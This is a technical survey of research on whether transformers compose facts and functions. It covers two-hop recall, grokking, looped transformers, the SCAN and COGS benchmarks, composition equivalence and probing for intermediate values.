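Ridley Scott directed *Alien* and was born in South Shields. The question "Where was the director of *Alien* born?" is a composition task g(f(x)), where f maps a film to its director and g maps a person to their birthplace. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the intermediate value, here Ridley Scott, the bridge entity. BERT and ALBERT had every link of a chain in their input, but here the network has to recall both facts from its weights, and a direct model has to do so before it outputs anything.

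Transformers can learn to answer two-hop questions that never appeared in training. But an ordinary transformer usually fails if the second fact appeared only on its own in training, even if it can recall each fact separately.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations to control which facts a network saw combined. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of these leads to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. The training set contains every fact on its own, plus two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts. This report calls the 38,000 facts that can appear in two-hop examples "composed" and the 2,000 that appear only on their own "isolated".

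The composed facts can form about 722,000 two-hop questions, and the main training set contained 273,600 of them. An eight-layer transformer fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on the remaining composed-fact questions never exceeded 9.2%, but it kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking, the delayed generalisation that Song and Ye found in larger models. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the transformer had made no progress after 2 million steps.

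The delay depended on the number of two-hop examples per composed fact. With 18 examples per fact, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set, but that training set contained about 95% of all possible combinations. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay.

In these tests, the two facts in a question were either both composed or both isolated. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) also tested questions with one fact of each kind, and found that only an isolated second fact prevented the model from composing the two.

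| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | Learned after long training |
| Isolated | Composed | Learned later still |
| Composed | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

Ye and colleagues then removed some composed facts from the second position in every training example. The network failed on questions that needed those facts in the second position, but it could still use them in the first.

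### Why the second fact needs its own copy

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the trained network. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to a vector from an earlier layer to find which token that vector would produce. They also replaced individual vectors with vectors from a run on a slightly different question and recorded how often the output changed. Both methods pointed to a two-stage circuit. By layer 5, the network has retrieved the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("director"). Later layers combine it with the second relation ("birthplace") and retrieve the answer.

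Each layer can use only the facts stored in its own weights. In the question "Where was Ridley Scott born?", Scott's name is in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve his birthplace. In "Where was the director of *Alien* born?", the network identifies Scott only in its middle layers, after the lower layers have run. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of Scott's birthplace, and training creates one only if that fact appears as the second step of some two-hop example.

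An isolated fact can still work as the first step, because the lower layers retrieve it in the usual way. The upper layers only have to recognise the bridge entity, whichever fact led to it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the bridge vector in a two-hop question with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later it became harmless, first for vectors from composed facts and then for vectors from isolated ones. Accuracy on the corresponding questions rose at about the same times.

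Zhang and colleagues also tried to supply the missing copy. After normal training, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, with internal vectors for the entity and relation as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact improved substantially, even though the extra training included no two-hop examples. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the logit lens results, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the predicted effect followed.

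Wang and colleagues found further support by training networks on a task that doesn't need a second copy of the facts, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age. They kept a tenth of the facts isolated. Generalisation again came late, but this time it included pairs of isolated facts. Both entities are in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages in parallel and the upper layers only have to compare them.

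### Why training moves from memorising to composing

A network can fit its training data without the two-stage circuit by storing every two-hop answer separately. Wang and colleagues think the network does this at first. When it had just fitted the training set, they could already read the bridge entity from the vector in layer 5, but that vector had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during the long delay, which suggests that the network was building the second stage.

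Wang and colleagues explain the change by arguing that composing is more efficient. In the main experiment, memorising requires storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items in total. Composing requires storing at most 78,000 items: the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, copies of the 38,000 that are composed. After the network fits the training data, weight decay still pushes it towards solutions with smaller weights, and they assume that storing fewer items requires smaller weights.

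This explains why the ratio of two-hop examples to facts matters more than dataset size. Extra two-hop examples increase the number of items a network must store to memorise the answers, but not the number it must store to compose them. Doubling the number of entities doubles both. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation. But the number of stored items is only a rough proxy for the size of the weights.

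Grokking is a pattern in a learning curve, and the circuit a network has learned cannot be identified from the curve alone. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that transformers that share weights between layers can learn the same circuit with or without grokking's long delay. Trained on data like Wang and colleagues', such a network took about a million steps to compose isolated facts reliably. With added two-hop examples that included each isolated fact in both positions, it learned the same circuit within 300,000 steps.

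When He and colleagues added examples with the isolated facts only in second position, accuracy again rose late, as in grokking. But they could no longer find the bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens, even when the answers were right. They call these networks "fake grokked". The logit lens could have missed a bridge entity encoded in another form, since an intermediate value need not resemble the token it stands for. However, these networks also failed to combine newly learned facts with old ones, which suggests they had learned a different solution.

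### Using one copy for both hops

If the upper and lower layers share their weights, the network can use a single copy of each fact for both steps. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The network then learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than composed ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this in looped (or recurrent-depth) transformers that passed the data through the same block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network never learned to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes in about 2,000. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as two passes, never learned to, however long it trained.

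Zhang and colleagues found that looping also works with real facts from the public database Wikidata, written as text. The table shows the accuracy of networks that passed the data through the same layers twice. GPT and Llama are two transformer designs.

| Design and data | Both facts composed | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, artificial facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
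| Llama, artificial facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An isolated second fact still lowers accuracy in most rows, so sharing weights does not completely solve the problem. A similar weakness appeared when He and colleagues taught their trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, the networks found the right bridge entity but not the answer.

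A likely reason is the form in which the second pass receives the bridge entity. The network learns Scott's birthplace from examples that contain Scott's name as a token, so the second pass can use the shared copy of this fact only if the internal vector for Scott resembles that token's embedding. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector at layer 1 when its token is in the input. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in a looped network and almost exactly zero in an ordinary one.

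*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a looped network called Baton. Between the two passes, Baton converts the predicted bridge entity into that entity's token embedding and makes that embedding available to the second pass. The best versions answered nearly all the questions about isolated facts. When Baton passed on the internal vector instead, accuracy fell to 3% or less, although the first pass still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time.

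A plain looped network failed in the same experiment, scoring at most 1.2% on isolated facts. One reason may be that Zhang and Chen used only two or four two-hop examples per composed fact, while Kohli and colleagues used about seven. The plain network also correctly answered less than a third of the new questions about composed facts, so it had barely learned to compose.

Converting predictions into embeddings isn't always enough either. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped network that does this at every position, and reports that it generalises sooner and better than a plain one. But this network also failed in Zhang and Chen's experiment. They suggest that the position producing the answer could copy its own prediction from the first pass, so training no longer strengthened the second step.

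The training objective also matters. All the results so far come from networks trained to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton on every token, the best version peaked at an average of 78% on isolated facts, then fell to 49%. It could still recall every fact on its own and usually found the right bridge entity, so the second step had deteriorated.

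Part of the problem is that the preceding text doesn't determine some of the tokens. After "the director of *Alien*'s", the next word could be "birthplace", "age" or any other relation. Zhang and Chen replaced these targets with probabilities, which removed the randomness of individual examples. This raised the peak to 93% but did not prevent the decline. In a version with idealised probabilities, the decline disappeared when, in two-hop sentences, they trained only on the answer. They don't know how the other tokens damage the second step.

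### The apparent success at 80 hops

A looped network can also make extra passes at test time, which might let it follow longer chains than it saw in training. In Kohli and colleagues' first results, several networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80. One of these made four passes through four layers in training, or 16 layers in all. With that many passes, it would have had to resolve five facts per layer to follow a chain of 80.

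The researchers used activation patching. They ran a network on a 60-hop question and on a second, random question of the same length. They then replaced one internal vector at a time in the first run with the matching vector from the second, for every position, layer and pass. Each time, they measured how much the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer changed.

Replacing a vector had a large effect on the answer only near the end of the sequence. If the network followed the whole chain, replacing an early vector should also change the answer, because every later step depends on the earlier ones. The network was predicting the answer from the last few relations and ignoring most of the chain.

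The last few relations in a question can be enough to determine its answer. Take a graph like the one in the two-hop experiments, where each of 2,000 entities has 20 of the 200 relations, and suppose a network is given only the last four relations in a question. This part of the chain could start at any of the 2,000 entities, but only about 200 of them have the first of the four relations. These lead to about 200 entities, of which about 20 have the second relation. About two of the entities reached from there have the third, and usually only one path can continue through the fourth. The four relations therefore nearly always determine the answer, whatever came before them.

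Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by building a new graph from permutations, with 200 entities and ten relations. Every entity has all ten relations, and no relation leads from two entities to the same one, so all 200 answers remain possible given only the end of the sequence.

There were still gains on the new data, but they were much smaller. Training moved to longer chains each time accuracy reached 95%. A network that made eight passes in training learned chains of up to 16 facts and could handle up to 24 with extra passes at test time. With six passes in training, the limits were 13 and 17. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 separate layers could not handle chains longer than those they had learned in training.

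The second network saw longer chains in training, which could explain part of the difference between six and eight passes. When both networks trained on chains of up to 12 facts, they reached 14 and 19 facts, so the number of passes mattered too.

A network trained with a varying number of passes needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but then quickly progressed to chains of 19. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the hard part is finding the rule, and that the network can then extend it to longer chains.

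Extra passes help up to a point, after which the correct answer's lead starts to shrink, a problem known as overthinking. Varying the number of passes during training slowed this decline.

These results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero, so that at first each pass left the data unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of a five-pass network gave different results even though only the seed changed. One run could not use extra passes to solve longer chains, one could do so reliably, and the other three improved to varying degrees but then showed overthinking.

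### Can different training data replace shared weights?

Ordinary transformers might also learn to compose isolated facts if they saw those facts in a different form. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of adding to the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday. All had ordinary biographies, but only one group also appeared in the added data. In most of the nine versions, that data contained two-hop statements.

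The best mixture gave 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about people in that group. For everyone else, accuracy never exceeded 2%. Forgetting could explain some of these failures, because in some conditions the network had lost more than half of the single facts about these other people. But accuracy was just as low in conditions where it still recalled over 80% of those facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added data taught the network associations about particular people rather than a reusable rule.

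Sentences that named the person in the middle did not help by themselves, even for the first group, where accuracy was 2%. Sentences that left out that person's name raised accuracy to 54%. This resembles Detkov and Thomson's finding that networks learned to combine actions only when the input did not show the state between them.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary eight-layer transformer to compose isolated facts without giving it any two-hop examples of them. They changed only where single facts appear in the input. A two-hop question has three tokens, such as "*Alien*, director, birthplace". A single fact normally starts at the first position, as in "Scott, birthplace". They also presented every fact after a meaningless placeholder, as in "placeholder, Scott, birthplace". This puts "birthplace" in third position, as in the two-hop question,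 and puts Scott where the network would retrieve the bridge entity.

On a small graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on combinations of isolated facts eventually reached 100%. It stayed near zero without the new format. Three further tests showed what the method needs:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network could not combine them.
- When all the composed facts but only some of the isolated ones did, it succeeded on some of the questions.
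- Without any two-hop examples, it could not combine facts of either kind.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the composed facts act as a link because they appear both in two-hop examples and in the new format. The network may learn to process the two in the same way and then extend this to isolated facts. But the new format does not require the upper layers to store anything, because Scott's name is in the input and the lower layers could still retrieve the birthplace. The accuracy scores show that the method works, but they do not establish that it creates the missing copies.

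On Wang and colleagues' original graph, which is ten times as large and has many more relations, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% before training ended. Putting only some of the isolated facts in the new format did not work there at all. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the gap but have not tested this. The result still shows that separate layers do not by themselves prevent a transformer from composing isolated facts.

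### When the facts are in the embeddings

The two-copy explanation assumes that facts are stored in the layers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that a network can store them in its embeddings instead. In this account, Scott's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each fact about Scott, such as birthplace and profession. A small feed-forward network then picks out the part needed to answer the question.

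Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this takes little space. For N entities with R relations each, embedding length only has to grow in proportion to R log N. They also found this structure in trained one-layer networks. In one test, they froze a trained network, invented new facts and calculated embeddings that would contain them. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its feed-forward layers had learned to select facts, not just store particular ones.

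A second hop is harder because *Alien*'s embedding identifies the director but does not contain the director's birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways for a direct model to answer questions with k hops. Its layers can store all the facts, which requires a width proportional to NR, or each embedding can contain the answers to every k-hop question about its entity. With 20 relations, each embedding would have to contain 20 answers for one hop, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. They also proved a lower bound showing that no direct model can avoid both requirements, but the exact trade-off between them is still unknown.

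A step-by-step model can avoid this problem. After it outputs "Ridley Scott", that name becomes part of its input, and Scott's embedding supplies the facts for the next step. A single layer is then enough for any number of hops, with embeddings only slightly longer than for one hop. The proof shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The same idea could explain why Baton needed the bridge entity's token embedding. An internal vector can identify Scott without containing any facts about him, but the embedding may contain them.

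## Do high scores on composition benchmarks show that a model composes?

A model can score well on a composition benchmark without composing if an easier method gives the same answers. For instance, the looped networks that seemed to follow chains of 80 facts mostly used the last few. Testing only on held-out combinations doesn't solve this. In November 2026, Pruthi and colleagues reported that small transformers got nearly every answer right in some tests on held-out sequences of functions and every answer wrong in others. The main difference was whether the training data contained another sequence with the same overall effect.

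### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN benchmark in 2018. A model reads a command and outputs the actions it stands for, so "run twice" becomes RUN RUN. SCAN splits its commands into training and test data in several ways. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that in the "jump" split, the training data contain "jump" on its own and every command without that word. The test data contain all the other commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The "turn left" split does the same with "turn left", and the length split tests models on longer action sequences than those in training.

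COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, asks a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. Here 2 stands for the eating, 1 for the hedgehog that does it, and 4 for the cake. COGS tests 21 kinds of new sentence. Wei notes in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) that 18 of these put new words into familiar structures, and only three require a new structure. One of these three moves phrases such as "the cake on the plate" from object to subject, as described earlier.

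New structures were much harder than new words. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that a small transformer scored 35% on COGS in 2020 but close to 0% on the new structures. A 2023 method scored over 99% on the new words but 0% on the new structures. In 2024, researchers tried transformers with up to 32 layers, which didn't help either.

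Later methods reached near-perfect scores on both benchmarks, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of them needed extra training data or major changes to the architecture. A method can also do well on one split and much worse on another. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a method that scored 82% on the "jump" split scored less than 52% on splits that make the combinations in training and test as different as possible. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a model trained on random grammars reached 99.59% on SCAN, while ordinary transformers trained on SCAN itself failed on longer commands and new templates.

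A high score sometimes comes from a system in which the network does only part of the task. Wei's system scored 90.7% on SLOG, a successor to COGS with 17 kinds of new structure, while the language models T5 and LLaMA scored about 40%. In Wei's system, a network labels each word with one of 26 grammatical types and a fixed parsing program then combines the words, so the system composes without the network having to learn how.

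Recent scores from ordinary language models are lower. In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reported that, after fine-tuning, two small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) scored 12 to 23% on SCAN's length split, 69 to 79% on "turn left" and 81 to 84% on COGS. Despite their COGS scores, the models may have failed completely on new structures. If all 21 kinds of sentence were equally common, a model that got the 18 kinds with new words right and the three with new structures wrong would score 86%.

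A high SCAN score from a much stronger model would be hard to interpret, because the benchmark has been public since 2018. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models in *The Curse of CoT* (2025) and warn that SCAN may have been in the models' training data. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) that even models capable of superhuman feats still cannot reliably solve new problems by combining familiar ones. They base this on earlier studies rather than new SCAN or COGS scores.

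Their own experiments resemble SCAN's length split. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When the model had to read a whole task at once, its progress on short tasks carried over poorly to long ones. It did much better when it could write code to split a long task into short pieces and pass them to copies of itself. A model can therefore score well on long tasks by explicitly dividing up the work, even if the underlying network can't handle a whole task at once.

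In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared transformers with small starting weights and strong weight decay to transformers with larger starting weights and weaker decay. The first group did better on SCAN's "turn left" split and on COGS, whatever the size of the training set. With 20,000 COGS examples, both groups scored above 99% in-distribution, but the first group still did clearly better on the held-out sentences. The researchers changed the two settings together, so either one could be responsible.

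Ali trained a very small two-layer transformer on SCAN's "jump" split, varying only the weight decay. Under all four schedules, including one with no decay, the network never got a complete answer right, although about half of its individual actions were correct. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because Ali's network may have been too small and the "jump" split is harder in one respect. In its training data, the action for jumping appears only in the answer to "jump", whereas in the "turn left" split, the action for turning left also appears in the answers to training commands such as "run left".

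### Different sequences with the same effect

Some SCAN commands have the same answer. "Jump twice after run" and "run and jump twice" both become RUN JUMP JUMP. If one is in the training data and the other is held out, the held-out command is a new combination of words, but its answer already appeared in training.

Two sequences of functions are equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Pruthi and colleagues call this relation composition equivalence.

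Sort, filter and mode are three functions that act on strings of letters. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. The functions can run in six orders, but the position of sort never affects the final result, which depends only on whether filter or mode comes first.

| Order | Result for "banana" | Result for "pepper" |
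|---|---|---|
| Filter before mode, sort anywhere | a | e |
| Mode before filter, sort anywhere | a | nothing |

The most frequent letter in "banana" is a, which is a vowel, so all six orders return it. In "pepper" it is p. Filtering for vowels first leaves "ee", so the answer is e. Taking the mode first gives p, which the filter then removes, leaving nothing.

Suppose the training data contain "sort, filter, mode" and the test contains "filter, sort, mode". A network can pass by treating both as a single function, "find the most frequent vowel", without learning what any step does on its own. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a test should count a sequence as new only if its overall function is new.

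### Scores with and without equivalent sequences

To measure how much equivalences matter, Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets with six functions each. In the first, every function replaces letters according to a random one-to-one table. No two sequences of these functions had the same effect on the 1,000 strings the researchers tried. The second dataset has more varied functions: sort, filter, mode, shift (which replaces each letter with the next one), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins them and drops repeated letters).

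Each sequence contained two to six functions without repeats, which allows 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. The researchers held out a random fifth of the sequences and trained small three-layer transformers on 100,000 examples of the remaining sequences. Direct models learned to output only the final string, and step-by-step models the string after every function. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right. Scores are averages over five seeds.

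In some versions of the test, the sequences also included identity steps, which leave the string unchanged.

| Functions | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 0% at every length | Nearly 100% |
| Random replacements with identity steps | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Varied functions | Partial success, best with four to six functions | Nearly 100% |
| Varied functions with identity steps | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

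Identity steps make the test easier because they create many equivalent sequences. Six functions and one identity step can form 7! = 5,040 sequences. These fall into 720 groups of seven, since the identity step can go in any of seven places without changing the result. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the sequences, nearly every held-out sequence still has an equivalent in the training data. The chance that all six of its equivalents are also held out is about 0.2⁶, or 1 in 16,000.

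The researchers also varied this overlap directly. They started from a split in which no held-out sequence had an equivalent in training, then swapped increasing numbers of sequences between the training and held-out sets. With random replacements and an identity step, direct models' accuracy rose with the overlap. The models needed to see at least four or five of the seven sequences in a group before they could handle the others. With varied functions, accuracy rose from 0.04 with no overlap to 0.70 with full overlap. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B language model showed the same trend.

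In 2024, Rahul Ramesh and colleagues reported that direct models had limited success in composing random one-to-one functions. Pruthi and colleagues think two features of that test probably account for this success. The reported accuracy covered training sequences as well as unseen ones, and the test used identity steps to make all sequences the same length. If a fifth of the tested sequences came from training, for example, a model that had memorised those and failed on all the others would score 20%. Pruthi and colleagues inferred this explanation from the earlier paper's methods, and the 0% in their own test supports it.

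### Is a match on 1% of inputs too loose?

With the varied functions, many sequences agree on some inputs but not on others. Pruthi and colleagues therefore compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs and linked a pair if their outputs matched more than 1% of the time. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed one group. They then repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds.

| Match needed to link two sequences | Accuracy with no groups shared | Accuracy with all groups shared |
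|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

For the lowest threshold, the paper's main text gives 0.01 for no sharing, but an appendix gives 0.004 for no sharing and 0.78 for full sharing. The trend is the same in every version.

A 1% match is far too weak to show that two sequences are the same function. The groups are looser still, because A and C can be grouped together when each matches B on different inputs, even if A and C never match each other. The 720 sequences of six functions formed only 14 groups. "Full sharing" therefore doesn't mean that every held-out sequence has a close equivalent in training, which helps explain why accuracy stopped at 0.70.

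But a low threshold is useful for making sure that a test has no overlap. If the training and held-out sets share no groups at the 1% threshold, no held-out sequence matches any training sequence on more than 1% of inputs. At the 95% threshold, a held-out sequence could match a training sequence on 94% of inputs and still count as having no equivalent.

The middle column can also be used to check whether copying could explain the scores. A network that copies handles each held-out sequence by applying the function of one training sequence. With no groups shared, its accuracy can't exceed the threshold, because no training sequence matches more often than that. The measured accuracy stays below the threshold in every row except the first, where the paper's other two figures fit the limit. All the scores, even the 0.84, are therefore low enough for copying to explain. A network that had learned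 the six functions separately could have exceeded the limit.

However, accuracy didn't rise in proportion to the overlap. According to the appendix, accuracy was 10% when half of the equivalences were shared and 45% when 70% were. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models need shared equivalences to succeed, but that sharing is not always enough. Some equivalences hold for only a few inputs, and some groups are too small to provide enough training examples.

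The groups also differ in more than their overall function. In one, most sequences end with union and then concatenate, so holding out the whole group removes most examples of that ending from training. The missing ending could partly explain the low accuracy. The random replacements avoid this problem because the held-out fifth of the sequences was chosen at random, and the direct models still scored 0%.

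### Can direct models compose a new function?

Direct models can succeed on held-out sequences that have a new overall function, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that they always fail. Ali's networks were also direct models that combined random one-to-one functions. With weight decay at a favourable time, they averaged 0.93 on held-out pairs, even though almost no two pairs could have had the same effect. In the arithmetic task, some networks learned to subtract 10, but no training pair did so.

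Stricter scoring explains only part of the difference. Ali's networks had to output one symbol, while those of Pruthi and colleagues had to get six letters right. If each letter independently had a 0.93 chance of being right, the whole string would be right about 65% of the time. But Ali's networks scored 0.15 without weight decay, and at that rate a six-letter string would almost never be right. The 0% score therefore resembles Ali's failed runs more than the successful ones.

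Pruthi and colleagues used weight decay, but they didn't test how its timing or the size of the starting weights affected the result. They also had only 24 training pairs, compared with Ali's 45. They stopped training once the loss levelled off, after 100 to 200 passes through the data, although grokking can come much later. The 0% score shows that the direct models did not learn to compose under these conditions, but longer training or different settings might have changed that.

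*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, proposes that transformers often solve multi-step problems by matching parts of the computation to parts they saw in training, which can look like composition. The paper calls this subgraph matching. In a long multiplication, for example, a model might recognise a familiar partial calculation without having learned to multiply in general.

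Under composition equivalence, a network reuses the function of a whole familiar sequence, while under subgraph matching it reuses the results of smaller familiar pieces. The results for random replacements are compatible with both explanations. Direct models never see the output of a single function, so they have no smaller pieces to match. Step-by-step models see the output of every function, and they scored nearly 100% on new sequences. Matching each familiar step and feeding its result into the next is one way for these models to compose.

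### Module coverage

Even step-by-step models can fail if the functions appear in unfamiliar places. Whether they do depends on module coverage, which is how fully the training data include each function in each position and next to every other function. A training set might contain sort many times but never as the first step, or contain both sort and shift but never one directly after the other.

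Pruthi and colleagues measured differences in position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For sequences of k functions,

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ Pⱼ(i) ln(Pⱼ(i)/Qⱼ(i)),

where Pⱼ(i) is how often function i appears in position j in the test, and Qⱼ(i) is how often it appears there in training. If the proportions are the same, D is 0. Suppose instead that the first step is sort in 90% of training sequences and shift in the other 10%, while in the test the proportions are reversed. The first position then contributes 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76, before the average over positions. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring functions.

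To create such differences, the researchers favoured half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, they gave each favoured function 220 times the weight of the others when drawing the sequences. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster with the varied functions, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts based on equivalences.

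Step-by-step models were more sensitive to changes in position when they used absolute position embeddings, which give each place in the sequence its own code. Relative embeddings, which represent the distance between two places, made the models more robust, particularly with random replacements. Changes in neighbouring pairs did less harm in that dataset, except in the most extreme cases, where some pairs were missing from training.

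A strong preference for certain functions also leaves fewer different sequences to learn from. In one experiment, there were 50 instead of 360. The researchers therefore trained other models on equally small sets without the preference. With the varied functions, the change in position still lowered accuracy, but by less than the original comparison suggested. With random replacements, that change accounted for nearly all of the loss.

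Module coverage also explains why step-by-step models did well when the number of functions was close to the trained number, but much worse when it was further away. A model trained on six functions and one identity step might be tested on three functions and four identity steps. Identity steps are then much more common at most positions than they were in training.

A missing position can even prevent a network from using an equivalence. With random replacements, direct models with absolute position embeddings stopped improving in accuracy once about half of the groups were shared. Most of their remaining errors were on sequences that began with the identity step.

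Equivalences can also make the scores of step-by-step models misleading. With the varied functions, these models sometimes gave the right final string after writing wrong intermediate ones, whereas with random replacements, every correct final answer came with correct intermediate strings. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would not show this difference.

### A test with real programs

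Programs written in different ways can also do the same thing. For example, one program might compute Fibonacci numbers with a loop and another by calling itself. Pruthi and colleagues used this to test Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model had to predict a program's output for a given input. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that draws its problems from websites such as LeetCode.

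The researchers chose nine problems, each with six different programs that solve it. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same total number of examples. The first copy's training data included none of these programs, the second's included four of the six programs for each of five problems, and the third's included four of the six for all nine.

Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when the model had trained on other programs for the same problems, and only slightly when it hadn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't simply linking a name to an answer. On a few problems, accuracy improved even without the added programs. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that other programs in the training data may have been similar enough to help.

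This supports the idea that equivalent programs can raise benchmark scores, but less strongly than the tests with artificial functions do. Programs that solve the same problem often share pieces of code as well as an overall function. The model may have become better at following those pieces, which would be closer to composing than to copying a known function. The researchers couldn't control the programs' length, step order or module coverage, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also tested only nine problems, on a model far less capable than the best current ones.

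## Do trained models compute the intermediate step?

A direct model outputs only g(f(x)), so its answers alone can't show whether it computed f(x) first. Researchers have to look for f(x) in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. Language models compute f(x) on the way to answering some kinds of two-step question, but they answer other kinds correctly with no detectable trace of it.

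### Reading, removing and replacing

Suppose a network has learned to add 3 to a number and then double the result. If it works in steps, then for x = 5 it first computes 8 and then 16.

Researchers can look for the 8 by decoding it from the activations, often with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen value from them. The logit lens also decodes activations but needs no extra training. Researchers can also remove a component and see which answers change, or replace an activation. For x = 7 the intermediate value is 10, so copying the activation that carries it into the run for x = 5 should change the answer from 16 to 20.

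All of these methods can mislead. When x = 5, a network that computes 2x + 6 has the value 10 after its first step, but a probe can still read 8 from it, because 8 = 10/2 + 3. Replacement doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because for x = 7 the second network's first step gives 14, and adding 6 also gives 20. Removal can make an important component look unimportant if another component compensates for the loss.

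A failed probe is also weak evidence that a value is missing. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made sets of ten arithmetic questions that differed in a single digit, and looked for that digit in the activations at the end of the question. In four language models, an ordinary probe identified the digit 12 to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. A probe that first subtracted what the ten versions had in common identified it about 80 to 95% of the time, so the activations did contain the digit. A probe could likewise miss an intermediate value in an unfamiliar code, such as the recoded values described earlier.

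A successful probe can be just as ambiguous. Probes could read the sum or difference of two digits just before one model wrote it, but they could also read four random functions of the same digits with 99 to 100% accuracy. If a network has a distinct code for each pair of digits, probes can read any function of the pair, whether or not the network computes it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects could change the network's count, even though probes read the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but replacing the object activations had little effect.

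### A readable country that did not affect the answer

Shalev Merin also tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B on prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The intermediate value is the country, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Replacing the whole activation at a city's name with one for a city in another country made the model answer with that country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts. But this also replaces the city, so it doesn't isolate the country. Shalev Merin therefore replaced only 24 directions that distinguish countries, after removing any part that merely copied the city's name. The answer still changed as predicted in 79% of pairs, and it stayed the same when both cities were in the same country. This is strong evidence that the model uses the country to find the capital.

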